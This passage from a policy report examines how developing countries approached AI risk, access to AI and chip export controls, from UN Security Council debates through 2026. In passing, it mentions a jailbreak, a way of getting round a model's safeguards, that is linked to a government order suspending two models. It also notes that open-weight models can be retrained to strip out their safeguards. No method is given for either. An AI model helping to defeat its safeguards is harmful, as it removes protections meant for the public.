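| Ghana | Suggested, through an arms race | Principles and frameworks; voluntary notifications | Whole UN membership | Not raised |
| Gabon | Not named | Regulatory framework with control mechanisms | UN; no body named | Raised as local ownership |
| Albania | Mentioned as a fear of others; biological weapons named | Updated rules and new safeguards | A role for the Security Council | Not raised |

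Five of the six countries belonged to the G77, so the group's near-silence on danger in May was poor evidence that its members had no such fears. But the Council meeting is also a biased source, because delegates in a debate on peace and security will talk about threats. A speech there shows that a government was willing to raise a danger, but it is little evidence of whether the government cared more about that danger than about cheap computing or better internet connections.

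The British presidency had asked for views on risk, but Mozambique and Ecuador were more explicit than Cleverly about AI that people cannot control. He warned about disinformation and weapons of mass destruction, and said AI should be "safe and predictable by design", but he did not discuss loss of control. The two countries' statements came about seven weeks before the British government published the aims of its summit. British officials heard the warnings early enough for them to influence those aims, but researchers in Britain and elsewhere had been giving the same warnings for years, so the government did not need to learn of the risk from Mozambique or Ecuador.

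### The dispute over the Security Council

Brazil and Ghana were uneasy about governments using the Council to decide what to do about AI. Brazil's França Danese said that people had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and that its peaceful uses would probably have the greatest effect on society, so it was premature to see AI mainly as a matter of international security. He asked members not to "overly securitize the topic", since AI affects every part of life. Brazil considered the General Assembly, with its universal membership, the best forum for a long-term discussion.

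He gave the example of a UN group on the security of information technology, open to all member states, which had been making gradual progress despite tensions between major powers. Brazil saw AI as part of that group's subject.

Agyeman argued that the Council should not write the principles alone, because the rest of the UN's members had "an equal stake" in how AI developed. He also said it would be difficult to limit AI's spread without global consensus. A rule that only fifteen governments agree on may do little if developers can work in any of the other 178 member states.

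Brazil and Ghana preferred to have the General Assembly handle AI. They would leave the Security Council at the end of 2023 and would then have more say in the Assembly, which may have made the argument for it more attractive. Mozambique and Ecuador, which had another year and a half to serve, did not object to the Council as the forum.

The Council has advantages too. It can bind every state, whereas the Assembly can only make recommendations. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to prevent terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction, a danger similar to the one Brazil described. It can also meet within hours in an emergency. Since the United States and China are permanent members, any rule it adopted on frontier AI would at least have the consent of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

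That last advantage has a serious drawback, because either country can veto a rule that would restrict its own companies. The Council could more easily agree to control how terrorists and small states use AI than to control the largest developers. Countries that import nearly all their AI therefore have a good reason to want the main discussion held elsewhere, although neither Brazil nor Ghana gave this reason.

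The disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Brazil wanted the Council to remain ready to respond to incidents involving AI, and Ghana wanted it to do more on technology for peacekeeping. Switzerland, which favoured an active Council, said the Council should be guided by the Assembly's work on the legal framework. All three could have accepted the Assembly developing general rules and the Council dealing with particular threats. The meeting ended without a decision on the matter.

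### China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates

China and Russia were also middle-income countries in 2023, but unlike Gabon they were permanent members with vetoes. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned about loss of control, comparing AI to a wild horse that might run away from people. He wanted to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and said people must be able "to press the pause button at critical moments". He did not say who would press it, or whether he meant stopping a single system or halting development altogether.

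Zhang said more about access than any of the six except Mozambique. He said developing countries needed equal access to AI "products and services" and more decision-making power. The demand for access suited China, which had AI products to sell. It was narrower than Mozambique's call for shared knowledge, because a country can have AI products and services and still depend on foreign companies for all of them.

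China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technological development. He did not name the United States, but its October 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China fit the description. China therefore had its own reasons for making a case that many developing countries supported. It expanded on these themes in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

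Russia, like Brazil, questioned whether the Council was the right place for the debate, but for different reasons. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said nobody had shown a real connection between AI and international peace and security. He had put the question to an AI system and took its answer as support for his view, although the answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. He wanted a professional discussion, probably lasting years, in existing specialised forums.

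Russia opposed any "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and rejected rules that one country imposed beyond its borders. This position would rule out an international inspectorate with authority over states, which was one possible version of the body that Guterres had welcomed. Polyanskiy also gave the longest account of the digital divide. He said 89 per cent of people in Europe had internet access, against 25 per cent in low-income countries, and that a smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa cost more than 40 per cent of the average monthly income. He used the figures to attack Western governments and technology companies, and offered developing countries no help.

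Omran Sharaf, a minister from the high-income United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to agree on common rules "before it is too late", and said AI's opportunities must rest on equality in design and access. But he also warned against over-regulation, because emerging countries needed flexible rules to keep innovating. None of the six low- and middle-income countries gave that warning. Several said they wanted room for innovation or the benefits of AI, but their proposals on regulation called for more of it.

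### Later debates in the Council

The Council held another meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, with the United States presiding. The briefings were less alarming than in 2023. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). The four low- and middle-income countries with elected seats concentrated on armed conflict, disinformation and unequal access, and none of them spoke of catastrophic or existential risk.

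Mozambique's foreign minister wanted legally binding standards for AI in armed conflict, as well as technology transfer and training for young people and women. The government did not use its last month on the Council to pursue its earlier proposal for a treaty on existential risk. It may still have been worried about loss of control, since a different minister was speaking and had other priorities.

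Ecuador made the most unusual proposal. Its foreign minister, Sommerfeld Rosero, said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual creation of an international regulator for "the physical products that make up artificial intelligence". She did not explain the phrase, but she most likely meant chips and other hardware. Chips are easier to count than software, so such a regulator could help governments find out who was training the most powerful models. It could also make chips even harder for poor countries to obtain. Sommerfeld Rosero seemed aware of that danger, because she insisted that any new legal regime must not entrench a divided world.

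Algeria and Sierra Leone, which had joined the Council in January 2024, paid more attention to dependence on others. Algeria's ambassador said that the growing AI divide concerned "sovereignty itself", and that developing countries should help design international work on AI security as equals. He also wanted a binding framework against unlawful military uses. Sierra Leone's ambassador feared that AI-enabled disinformation could destabilise African societies with weak digital infrastructure. He asked for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", the weak wording standard in UN texts, and supported a global AI fund, as did Guyana, a high-income member of the G77.

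Russia again objected to discussing AI in the Council. Slovenia answered that the risks were already real, citing reports that AI was helping to select targets in Gaza, and said the Council could complement the General Assembly's work. None of the developing countries with elected seats repeated Brazil and Ghana's earlier objection. By then the Assembly had adopted the Global Digital Compact and two resolutions on AI, so there was less reason to fear that the Council would take over the subject. But US Secretary of State Antony Blinken wanted Council members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", a much larger role than Brazil or Ghana had been willing to give them.

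On 24 September 2025 the Council held an open debate, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the signature event of South Korea's presidency. Countries without a seat could also speak, which addressed part of Ghana's complaint, though only members could vote on any decision.

The briefings again covered loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warned that AI could eventually operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an unofficial transcript. The developing countries in the UN's press account of the opening sitting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, raised more immediate concerns. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI lowered the threshold for using force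 and left less time for diplomacy. He pointed to that year's fighting with India, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Yemen's representative feared an uncontrollable escalation if terrorists obtained the technology, a concern about what people would do with AI rather than about AI escaping human control.

African ministers and leaders spoke about power. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled how Africans had suffered from earlier inventions, including gunpowder. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and he did not want the continent to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. His two complaints are connected because a country without its own computing capacity depends on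 foreign suppliers and has less say over which systems they try out on its people.

Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power. The United States, under a new administration, said it totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and called concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. Nine months earlier, Blinken had wanted the Council to help enforce international norms. With a permanent member now opposed, the Council was unlikely to adopt binding rules. The countries that wanted them were left with the General Assembly, which Brazil and Ghana had preferred in 2023. No state has a veto there, but its resolutions are not binding.

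## What did developing countries mean by access to AI technology?

Developing countries asked for access to AI throughout 2023, but they meant several things by it. A clinic in Dakar that writes letters with a foreign chatbot has access to a finished model, but the company behind it sets the price and can withdraw it. A government that owns advanced chips, or can afford to rent them, has access to compute and can run a model on its own terms, though it also needs data and people with the skills to use it. With enough chips, data and skilled people, a country can build its own systems, but almost no developing country could afford to train a frontier model. Many governments also asked for a share in making the rules for AI.

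Each kind of access depends on different people. A company can usually decide for itself to open its chatbot to a new country. Getting chips takes money and depends on American export law, building skills takes years of teaching, and having a say in the rules depends on other governments. A summit could therefore improve one kind of access without changing the others.

### The Havana Declaration

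The leaders of the Group of 77 (G77) adopted the *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023) at their September 2023 summit on science, technology and innovation. It carries more weight than the statement on AI that the group's diplomats made in May.

The leaders mentioned AI once, in paragraph 31, which is mostly about internet connections. They called for "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*, an analysis of the text, is mistaken in finding no reference to AI. The leaders wanted a fairer share in building AI as well as in using it. "Ethical" and "reliable" are the only hints of concern about AI's risks, and the leaders did not mention misuse of AI, loss of control or catastrophe.

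In their declaration, the G77 leaders supported "open-science models", by which they meant giving citizens access to research results. Digital Watch described this as support for open-source models, and thought it could shape the group's position on AI. But a government can want free scientific journals without wanting anyone to be able to download a frontier model, so the declaration doesn't show that the group had taken a side on open AI.

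Most of what matters for AI in the declaration is in paragraphs that don't mention it. In paragraph 33, the leaders recognised that "no restrictions should be imposed" on developing countries' access to information and communication materials, equipment and technology, which include AI chips. Taken literally, this would rule out every export control on AI chips for developing countries, even one meant to keep them from a weapons programme, because the leaders made no exception for security. They could make such a broad statement because the declaration isn't binding.

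In paragraph 10 they rejected "technological monopolies" and said that dominant states should not use their advances as "tools for containment and suppression" of other states' development. The second complaint is about governments, not companies, and it fits China's quarrel with the United States much better than the problems of a country like Chad. A clearer sign of Chinese drafting is in paragraph 7, where the leaders endorsed "extensive consultations, joint contributions and shared benefits" and a community of shared future for humankind. Both are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy, and the Chinese government applied the first phrase to AI a month later. Other members may have fully agreed, and Cuba, as a target of American sanctions, had its own reasons to. But the strongest language on restrictions is poor evidence of what most of the 134 members wanted.

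Paragraph 39 is closer to the group's earlier position. It repeats the May demand for preferential access and an end to "discriminatory restrictions" in slightly firmer words. In May the group had asked governments to evaluate the need for an international technology framework. The leaders now said that one should be considered, that it should include the Global Digital Compact, and that it "should offer preferential access". This gave their diplomats something definite to pursue when negotiations on the Compact began. The leaders still didn't say which technologies they meant or who would pay.

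The leaders were more specific about skills and money. They wanted strategies to counter brain drain, the emigration of specialists whom poor countries have paid to train. Without naming a sum, they urged developed countries to provide technology transfer, technical help, training and finance from "new, additional, and predictable resources", which at the UN means money on top of existing aid.

The speeches at the summit help explain the emphasis. Cuba's president said that ten economies held 90 per cent of the world's patents in advanced digital production and made 70 per cent of the related exports (Díaz-Canel, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Miguel Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, President of the Republic of Cuba*). He called the brain drain a contribution from poor countries to rich ones that was larger than development aid. He also complained that the United States blocked Cuban researchers from many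 scientific websites. His complaint was about knowledge in general, and he did not mention AI.

Guyana's prime minister, Mark Phillips, asked in *Statement by Honourable Prime Minister Brigadier (Ret’d), Mark Phillips* for international cooperation and support for local laws to deal with the "ethical, legal, and political considerations" that AI raised. Guyana had just become a high-income country, but the request suits a poorer one equally well, because a government that has no use for a supercomputer may still need a lawyer who understands AI.

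The clearest call in Havana for developing countries to have a say in the rules came from UN Secretary-General Guterres. In *Science, Technology, Innovation 'Can Forge Solidarity, Solve Common Problems'*, he told the leaders that new rules for technology "cannot just be written by the wealthy and the privileged", and promised that his advisory body on AI would include experts from G77 countries. The leaders themselves asked for more representation in global decision-making, but they did so in a paragraph about reforming international finance.

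### Three other texts of 2023

The leaders of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) met in Johannesburg in August. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) said the five countries had agreed to launch an AI study group soon within the existing BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He wanted the study group to expand technological cooperation, "jointly fend off risks" and develop standards that would make AI more secure, controllable and equitable.

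The five leaders' joint declaration gives this much less support than one would expect. Its 94 paragraphs mention neither AI nor the study group (BRICS, 2023). The leaders objected to unilateral coercive measures, acknowledged "various digital divides" among their countries and urged donors to transfer technology to developing countries, but only in discussing development in general. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation*, a later Chinese account, says their 2022 declaration had already called for joint work on AI's risks and ethical dilemmas. It also confirms that BRICS set up the study group in 2023. Both accounts of the group are Chinese, and China probably had the most to gain from it, because it had the largest AI industry of any member and wanted forums without the United States.

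G20 leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September. Their declaration, which the G20 Research Group has published in full, has a short section on AI. The leaders wanted to "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks", listed concerns such as bias, privacy and human oversight, and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They did not mention chips or compute. As members, the United States and China both had to agree to the text, so it could hardly have taken a position on their dispute over chips.

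India, the host, gained more from the passages on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for things like identity and payments, which it had already built at home. The other leaders welcomed its plan for an online library of these systems and took note of its proposal to help low- and middle-income countries pay for their own. The African Union became a permanent member of the G20 at the summit, which gave African governments a share in making rules and probably mattered more to most of them than the AI section did.

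On 18 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), comes closer to the developing countries' demands than anything else a major power published that year. In it, the Chinese government said that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that developers should share AI knowledge and release technologies on open-source terms. It supported help for developing countries, a stronger voice for them, and UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for tests based on levels of risk, action against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and AI that "always remains under human control".

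The initiative also served China. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* places it in China's rivalry with the United States over technology and standards. In opposing "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain, the Chinese government repeated a complaint its ambassador had made in the Security Council in July. Developing countries still shared this interest, and a Kenyan start-up could benefit from an open Chinese model whatever the motive for releasing it. But the government did not promise any particular amount of money, training or compute, and a country that can't afford the chips gains little from an equal right to develop AI.

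| Kind of access | Havana (G77) | Johannesburg (BRICS) | New Delhi (G20) | China's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using finished models | Fairer access to AI and use of it | Nothing on AI | A fair share of AI's benefits | Equal right to use AI |
| Chips and compute | No restrictions on digital equipment | Concern about coercive measures in general | Nothing | Against barriers in the AI supply chain |
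| Data and skills | Training, finance, action on brain drain | Training and technology transfer in general | Help with digital public infrastructure | Shared knowledge and assistance |
| Building one's own systems | Preferential access to advanced technologies | Nothing on AI | Nothing | Equal right to develop AI; open source |
| A share in the rules | More representation, in a passage on finance | More representation in international bodies | A permanent seat for the African Union | More representation in AI governance; talks at the UN |

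### American controls on AI chips

American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, so American law has a large influence on who can own them. It works mainly through licences, which sellers must get from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, before shipping certain chips to certain places. The Bureau normally grants a licence under a presumption of approval and refuses one under a presumption of denial.

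In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also restricted some chipmaking machines. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau justified the controls by arguing that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed versions for China that exchanged data slightly more slowly.

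The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of data exchange. It also extended the controls to many more countries, drawn from its existing lists of countries that raise concerns about security, missiles or arms embargoes. For most of the added countries, including Egypt and Vietnam, it set a presumption of approval. For countries under an American arms embargo, and for companies with headquarters or a parent company there, it set a presumption of denial. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the embargoed countries as of 2026. They include Iran and Belarus, an ally of Russia, but also Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti, which are not known to train frontier models. The list also includes Cuba, which chaired the G77 in 2023.

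When the G77's leaders objected to restrictions in September 2023, the new chip controls were aimed mainly at China. When the second rule took effect two months later, the controls covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most of these were developing countries. The leaders' objection predated the second rule, but its wording was general enough that it soon applied to far more of their countries.

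American policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips going to China with a case-by-case review. One condition was that shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers.

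The present rules date from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all members of the G77. They also need a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that rents a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate new requirement, with exceptions for approved companies.

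The official reason for choosing the five countries was a fear that traders were passing chips on to China, Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) reported. The rule doesn't explain why Brazil was included, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely reason is a data centre at the port of Pecém. The list may grow, since the rule includes a procedure for adding countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

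Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) explains that a seller needs no licence if the buyer in one of the five countries has an American parent company, though the seller must report each month to the Bureau. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can. Brazilians may still be able to rent as much compute as before, but owning it has become harder. The same newspaper reports that officials will judge applications partly by how far Brazil's authorities cooperate with the United States, and that countries which tolerate evasion could face restrictions on other trade.

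The governments affected were cautious. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) contained no statement from Brazil's government in the first day or so. Malaysia's trade minister promised to notify 117 approved data-centre projects so that they could comply, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. None of these responses came close to the Havana position that developing countries should face no restrictions at all. A country that earns a great deal from American technology companies has good reason to be more polite when it speaks alone than when it speaks as part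 of a group of 134.

### Where the computing power is

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that it had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers they identified in early 2025, and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, rich and poor, shared the remaining tenth. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it is still likely that the United States had most of the compute.

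Sales figures are a misleading guide to where chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics but used only about 1 per cent of the chips, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics. Singapore's prime minister said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country.

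Malaysia is the best example of a developing country that does have the machines. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new American rules could, in the worst case, cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. But the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the large data-centre operators were mostly Western and used the machines mainly for their own needs. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes the trade minister telling parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips."

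Malaysia gains construction work, exports and perhaps some skills from its data centres. But investment figures and maps of data centres don't show whether Malaysian researchers can use the compute. The pledges to share compute that governments and companies made at later summits likewise don't show whether researchers can use it.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In 2026, American restrictions extended to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* links the order to a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported.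 It restored access when the department lifted the order.

In South Africa, Dewald van Staden, a co-founder of the start-up Siglia, found on the Sunday morning that the 275 software agents building products for his clients had stopped. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, he called the order "effectively a 100% embargo on top-tier AI" and compared it to rich countries' hoarding of COVID-19 vaccines. In Havana, Guterres had made the same comparison about technology. The comparison fits less well here, since the order cut off Germany and Japan as completely as South Africa, and Anthropic's response cut off Americans too.

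The Indian article in Mint made the stronger point that an institution with no part in the dispute had lost a tool because of "a directive from a government it did not answer to". It proposed that India build its own AI, which is realistic for India but much less so for most of the G77. Both reactions came from the private sector and the press, not from governments.

Until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use Claude, and some got round the block with software that hid their location. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, writes that the country's digital ministry then announced official access after approaching Anthropic. Neither side explained what had changed. The Congo remains on the American list of embargoed countries, so although its people can now use Claude, its companies would struggle to buy the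 chips to run their own model.

### Wide access and the danger of misuse

Developing countries have their own interest in keeping the most dangerous AI systems from people who would misuse them, whatever they think of American motives for restricting access. If a terrorist group used a model to help make a pathogen, the disease would spread to countries that had no part in building the model, and would probably kill the most people where hospitals are weakest. Brazil had warned the Security Council about AI-designed pathogens, and Ghana about terrorists in Africa.

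Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make this problem harder. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, block users and correct faults. It can do none of this once it has published the weights, and a user can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards for far less than it cost to build. Chips are easier to control because few companies can make the best ones and officials can count them. Chip controls may not stop a determined state, but they could delay it while others prepare defences.

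Supporters of wide access can answer that nearly all use is harmless and that the restrictions are poorly targeted. An embargo list treats a university in Port-au-Prince much like a military laboratory. Smugglers who move chips through several companies may escape the controls, while an honest buyer with no export lawyer gives up. A health service that relies on a foreign model can also lose it overnight, as Siglia lost its agents. For a country without a frontier company of its own, an open model is the best protection against such a loss because nobody can take it back, though this is also why open weights alarm people who worry about misuse.

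Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular model would add to what a criminal could already do. If the British government's discussion paper was right that the models of 2023 added only a little, the case for open release was strong at the time, and the Havana leaders lost little by ignoring misuse. But the paper predicted that the danger would grow, so the same argument may not hold for the models of 2026. Countries that want open models therefore also have a reason to want good tests of them.

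The conflict also depends on the kind of access. Countries can help make the rules without gaining any dangerous capability. Training officials or connecting a village to the internet adds very little risk. A company can let people in almost any country use its chatbot while monitoring for abuse, although those users remain dependent on the company. The conflict is hardest to resolve when access means open weights for the most capable models or enough compute to train new ones. Few developing countries were in a position to use that much compute in 2023, and most of what the G77 asked for in Havana had little to do with either.

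None of the 2023 texts resolved what to do when wider access to AI would also make misuse easier. The G77's leaders opposed restrictions without discussing misuse. The Chinese government wanted both open-source AI and action against its misuse by terrorists, but did not say what should happen when these aims conflicted. Mozambique argued in the Security Council that sharing knowledge would itself reduce misuse. That is plausible for skills, since a government that understands AI is better at spotting its abuse, but it is a weak argument for publishing a model that can help to design a pathogen.

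A rule based on the amount of compute could reduce the conflict. The American control on rented compute works partly this way. A Congolese company that rents a few dozen chips abroad is far below the threshold, while a Chinese company training a frontier model would exceed it. The licensing rule for Brazil and the four Asian countries has no such threshold, so it can affect a hospital that wants a single server. The unpopular AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted smaller orders. Such an exemption would give most developing countries much of the chip access they can actually use, with little harm to security.

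## How prominent was AI risk in developing countries' General Assembly speeches in autumn 2023?

About 20 low- and middle-income countries mentioned AI in the General Debate, the General Assembly's annual round of speeches, which ran from 19 to 26 September 2023. Most gave it a sentence or two. Only St Vincent and the Grenadines called it an existential threat, in a passage that its prime minister seems not to have read out. Because leaders chose their own topics, these speeches are a better guide to governments' priorities than the speeches at that July's Security Council meeting, where Britain had set AI as the topic.

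### How many countries mentioned AI

Diplo, which runs Digital Watch, found that 39 speeches mentioned AI (Digital Watch, *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*). Three of the speakers represented the UN, the European Union and the Holy See, which leaves 36 member states, or nearly a fifth of the total. This was a sharp rise from 2022, when only a few countries, such as the Philippines and Rwanda, mentioned AI (Digital Watch, *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78*). For comparison, International IDEA (2023), which promotes democracy, found that 37 per cent of countries mentioned democracy in the same debate. *DW Weekly #129* (2023), a Digital Watch newsletter published before the debate ended, reported that more than a third of leaders had voiced concern about AI risks, which is hard to reconcile with the final count.

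Digital Watch's *AI at UNGA78* lists speakers from 15 developing countries, counting Venezuela, which the World Bank did not classify that year. Lesotho's inclusion is doubtful because the UN's summary of its speech mentions only digital technology in general. A longer Digital Watch compilation, *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), adds Indonesia, Morocco, Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Zambia. It describes China as silent on digital issues, but China's vice-president, Han Zheng, spoke about AI. Removing Lesotho and adding China and the other five countries brings the total to 20.

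| Main emphasis | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|
| Access to AI or its benefits | Indonesia, Morocco, Serbia, Turkmenistan, Zambia |
| Control of AI by a few | Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Misuse, regulation and responsible use | Bulgaria, China, Ethiopia, India, Nepal, North Macedonia |
| Weapons | Costa Rica, Philippines, Ukraine |
| Work and education | Argentina |
| A threat or challenge, not specified | Cameroon, Somalia |
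| AI beyond control, or an existential threat | St Vincent and the Grenadines |

Twenty of the UN's roughly 130 low- and middle-income members mentioned AI in their speeches, or about one in seven. Sixteen of them belonged to the G77, and the other four were European. In the same sources, 22 of the 60 or so high-income members mentioned AI, more than a third, so rich countries were more than twice as likely to bring it up. The UN's communications department used AI to analyse the speeches and found a similar pattern. In UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*, AI is a prominent theme only for the group of Western European and other states. African leaders concentrated on climate, development and security, and climate came first in Latin America and the Caribbean.

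The count of twenty is probably too low, since each compiler missed speeches that another found. *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* (Peltz 2023), an Associated Press report, also named Namibia and East Timor, though Digital Watch recorded them as speaking only about digital technology in general. The sorting is rough too, because a country's place in the table often depends on one sentence, and some countries could go in two rows. Leaving AI out of a speech also doesn't prove indifference, since a leader with 15 minutes to cover a war, a debt crisis and a drought may not mention it even if officials at home are working on it.

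### What the speeches said

Indonesia's foreign minister, Retno Marsudi, asked most directly for access, saying that technology should not be only for a select few and that access to safe and secure digital technology, including AI, was crucial for developing countries' future growth. Zambia's foreign minister, Stanley Kakubo, wanted AI to improve healthcare and farming, and asked for investment in digital infrastructure and for affordable devices and internet services, as Digital Watch reported. Neither minister is recorded as asking for advanced chips or a chance to train frontier models.

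Some rich countries also argued for access. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, worried that AI would deepen divisions if only richer countries could use it, and South Korea's president wanted fair access.

Venezuela and Nicaragua were more concerned with who controlled the technology. Venezuela's foreign minister wanted regulation to stop a few people from taking control of the new tools. He also objected to their use to "destabilize legitimate governments", a phrase that a government could easily use against its domestic critics. Nicaragua's foreign minister said that his people's blood and resources had helped make these advances possible, and demanded full participation in them. He warned that they were weapons of mass destruction in malevolent hands. The United States had sanctions on both governments, which gave them a particular reason to resent technology that American companies controlled.

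Nepal's prime minister, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, said that AI and cyberspace lacked international governance and needed multilateral regulation, and he wanted informed discussion of how to prevent misuse. Ethiopia's deputy prime minister asked for AI to be used responsibly and for the benefit of humanity. Argentina's president said that robots and AI were forcing people to rethink education and how to preserve work. Somalia's prime minister used the strongest language of the four, citing "new and terrifying threats" from technologies such as AI, but he did not say what the threats were.

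Digital Watch reported that Ralph Gonsalves, prime minister of St Vincent and the Grenadines, said the world was doing little about existential threats from climate change, nuclear weapons and AI, but he probably left this out when he spoke. The text that Gonsalves (2023) circulated includes the passage, which says that the risk of disasters caused by people, including disasters from AI, was far greater than "at any time since the origin of the human species". But the passage is in square brackets, and it doesn't appear in the verbatim record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session, 12th plenary meeting* (2023). The record also lacks the other bracketed passages, so the brackets probably marked what he would skip to save time.

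Gonsalves's only spoken reference to AI was the phrase "the seemingly uncontrollable chariots of artificial intelligence". It came in a long list of causes of insecurity and conflict that also included racism, pandemics, food insecurity and the refusal of former colonial powers to pay reparations. The written passage is still evidence of his government's view, since the government published it, but nobody in the hall heard it. AI takes up only a few lines of the written text, which runs to about twenty pages.

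Several high-income members of the G77 said more than most of the 20. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, predicted that AI agents would negotiate with people who often couldn't tell they were dealing with a machine. He wanted an inclusive global dialogue to begin at the UN. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, described how schoolboys had used AI to make pornographic images of a girl, and asked for a framework based on human rights. Both governments had the officials and technical experience to develop these specific concerns.

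Neither Digital Watch nor the other compiler recorded any mention of AI by the six developing countries that had discussed it in the Security Council in July. They also recorded none by Bangladesh, which had warned of profound risks to humanity in May. Its prime minister talked about investing in a "Smart Bangladesh" and about terrorists who misuse information technology, according to the United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*. The earlier warnings may have been sincere, but they came from ambassadors and ministers in meetings about AI, and the same governments apparently chose other subjects when the choice was theirs.

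### Climate and the competition for attention

Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that AI was not an immediate focus for many because the climate crisis was taking up all the attention. Barbados is a high-income country, but as a small island exposed to hurricanes, it has much the same climate concerns as poorer islands.

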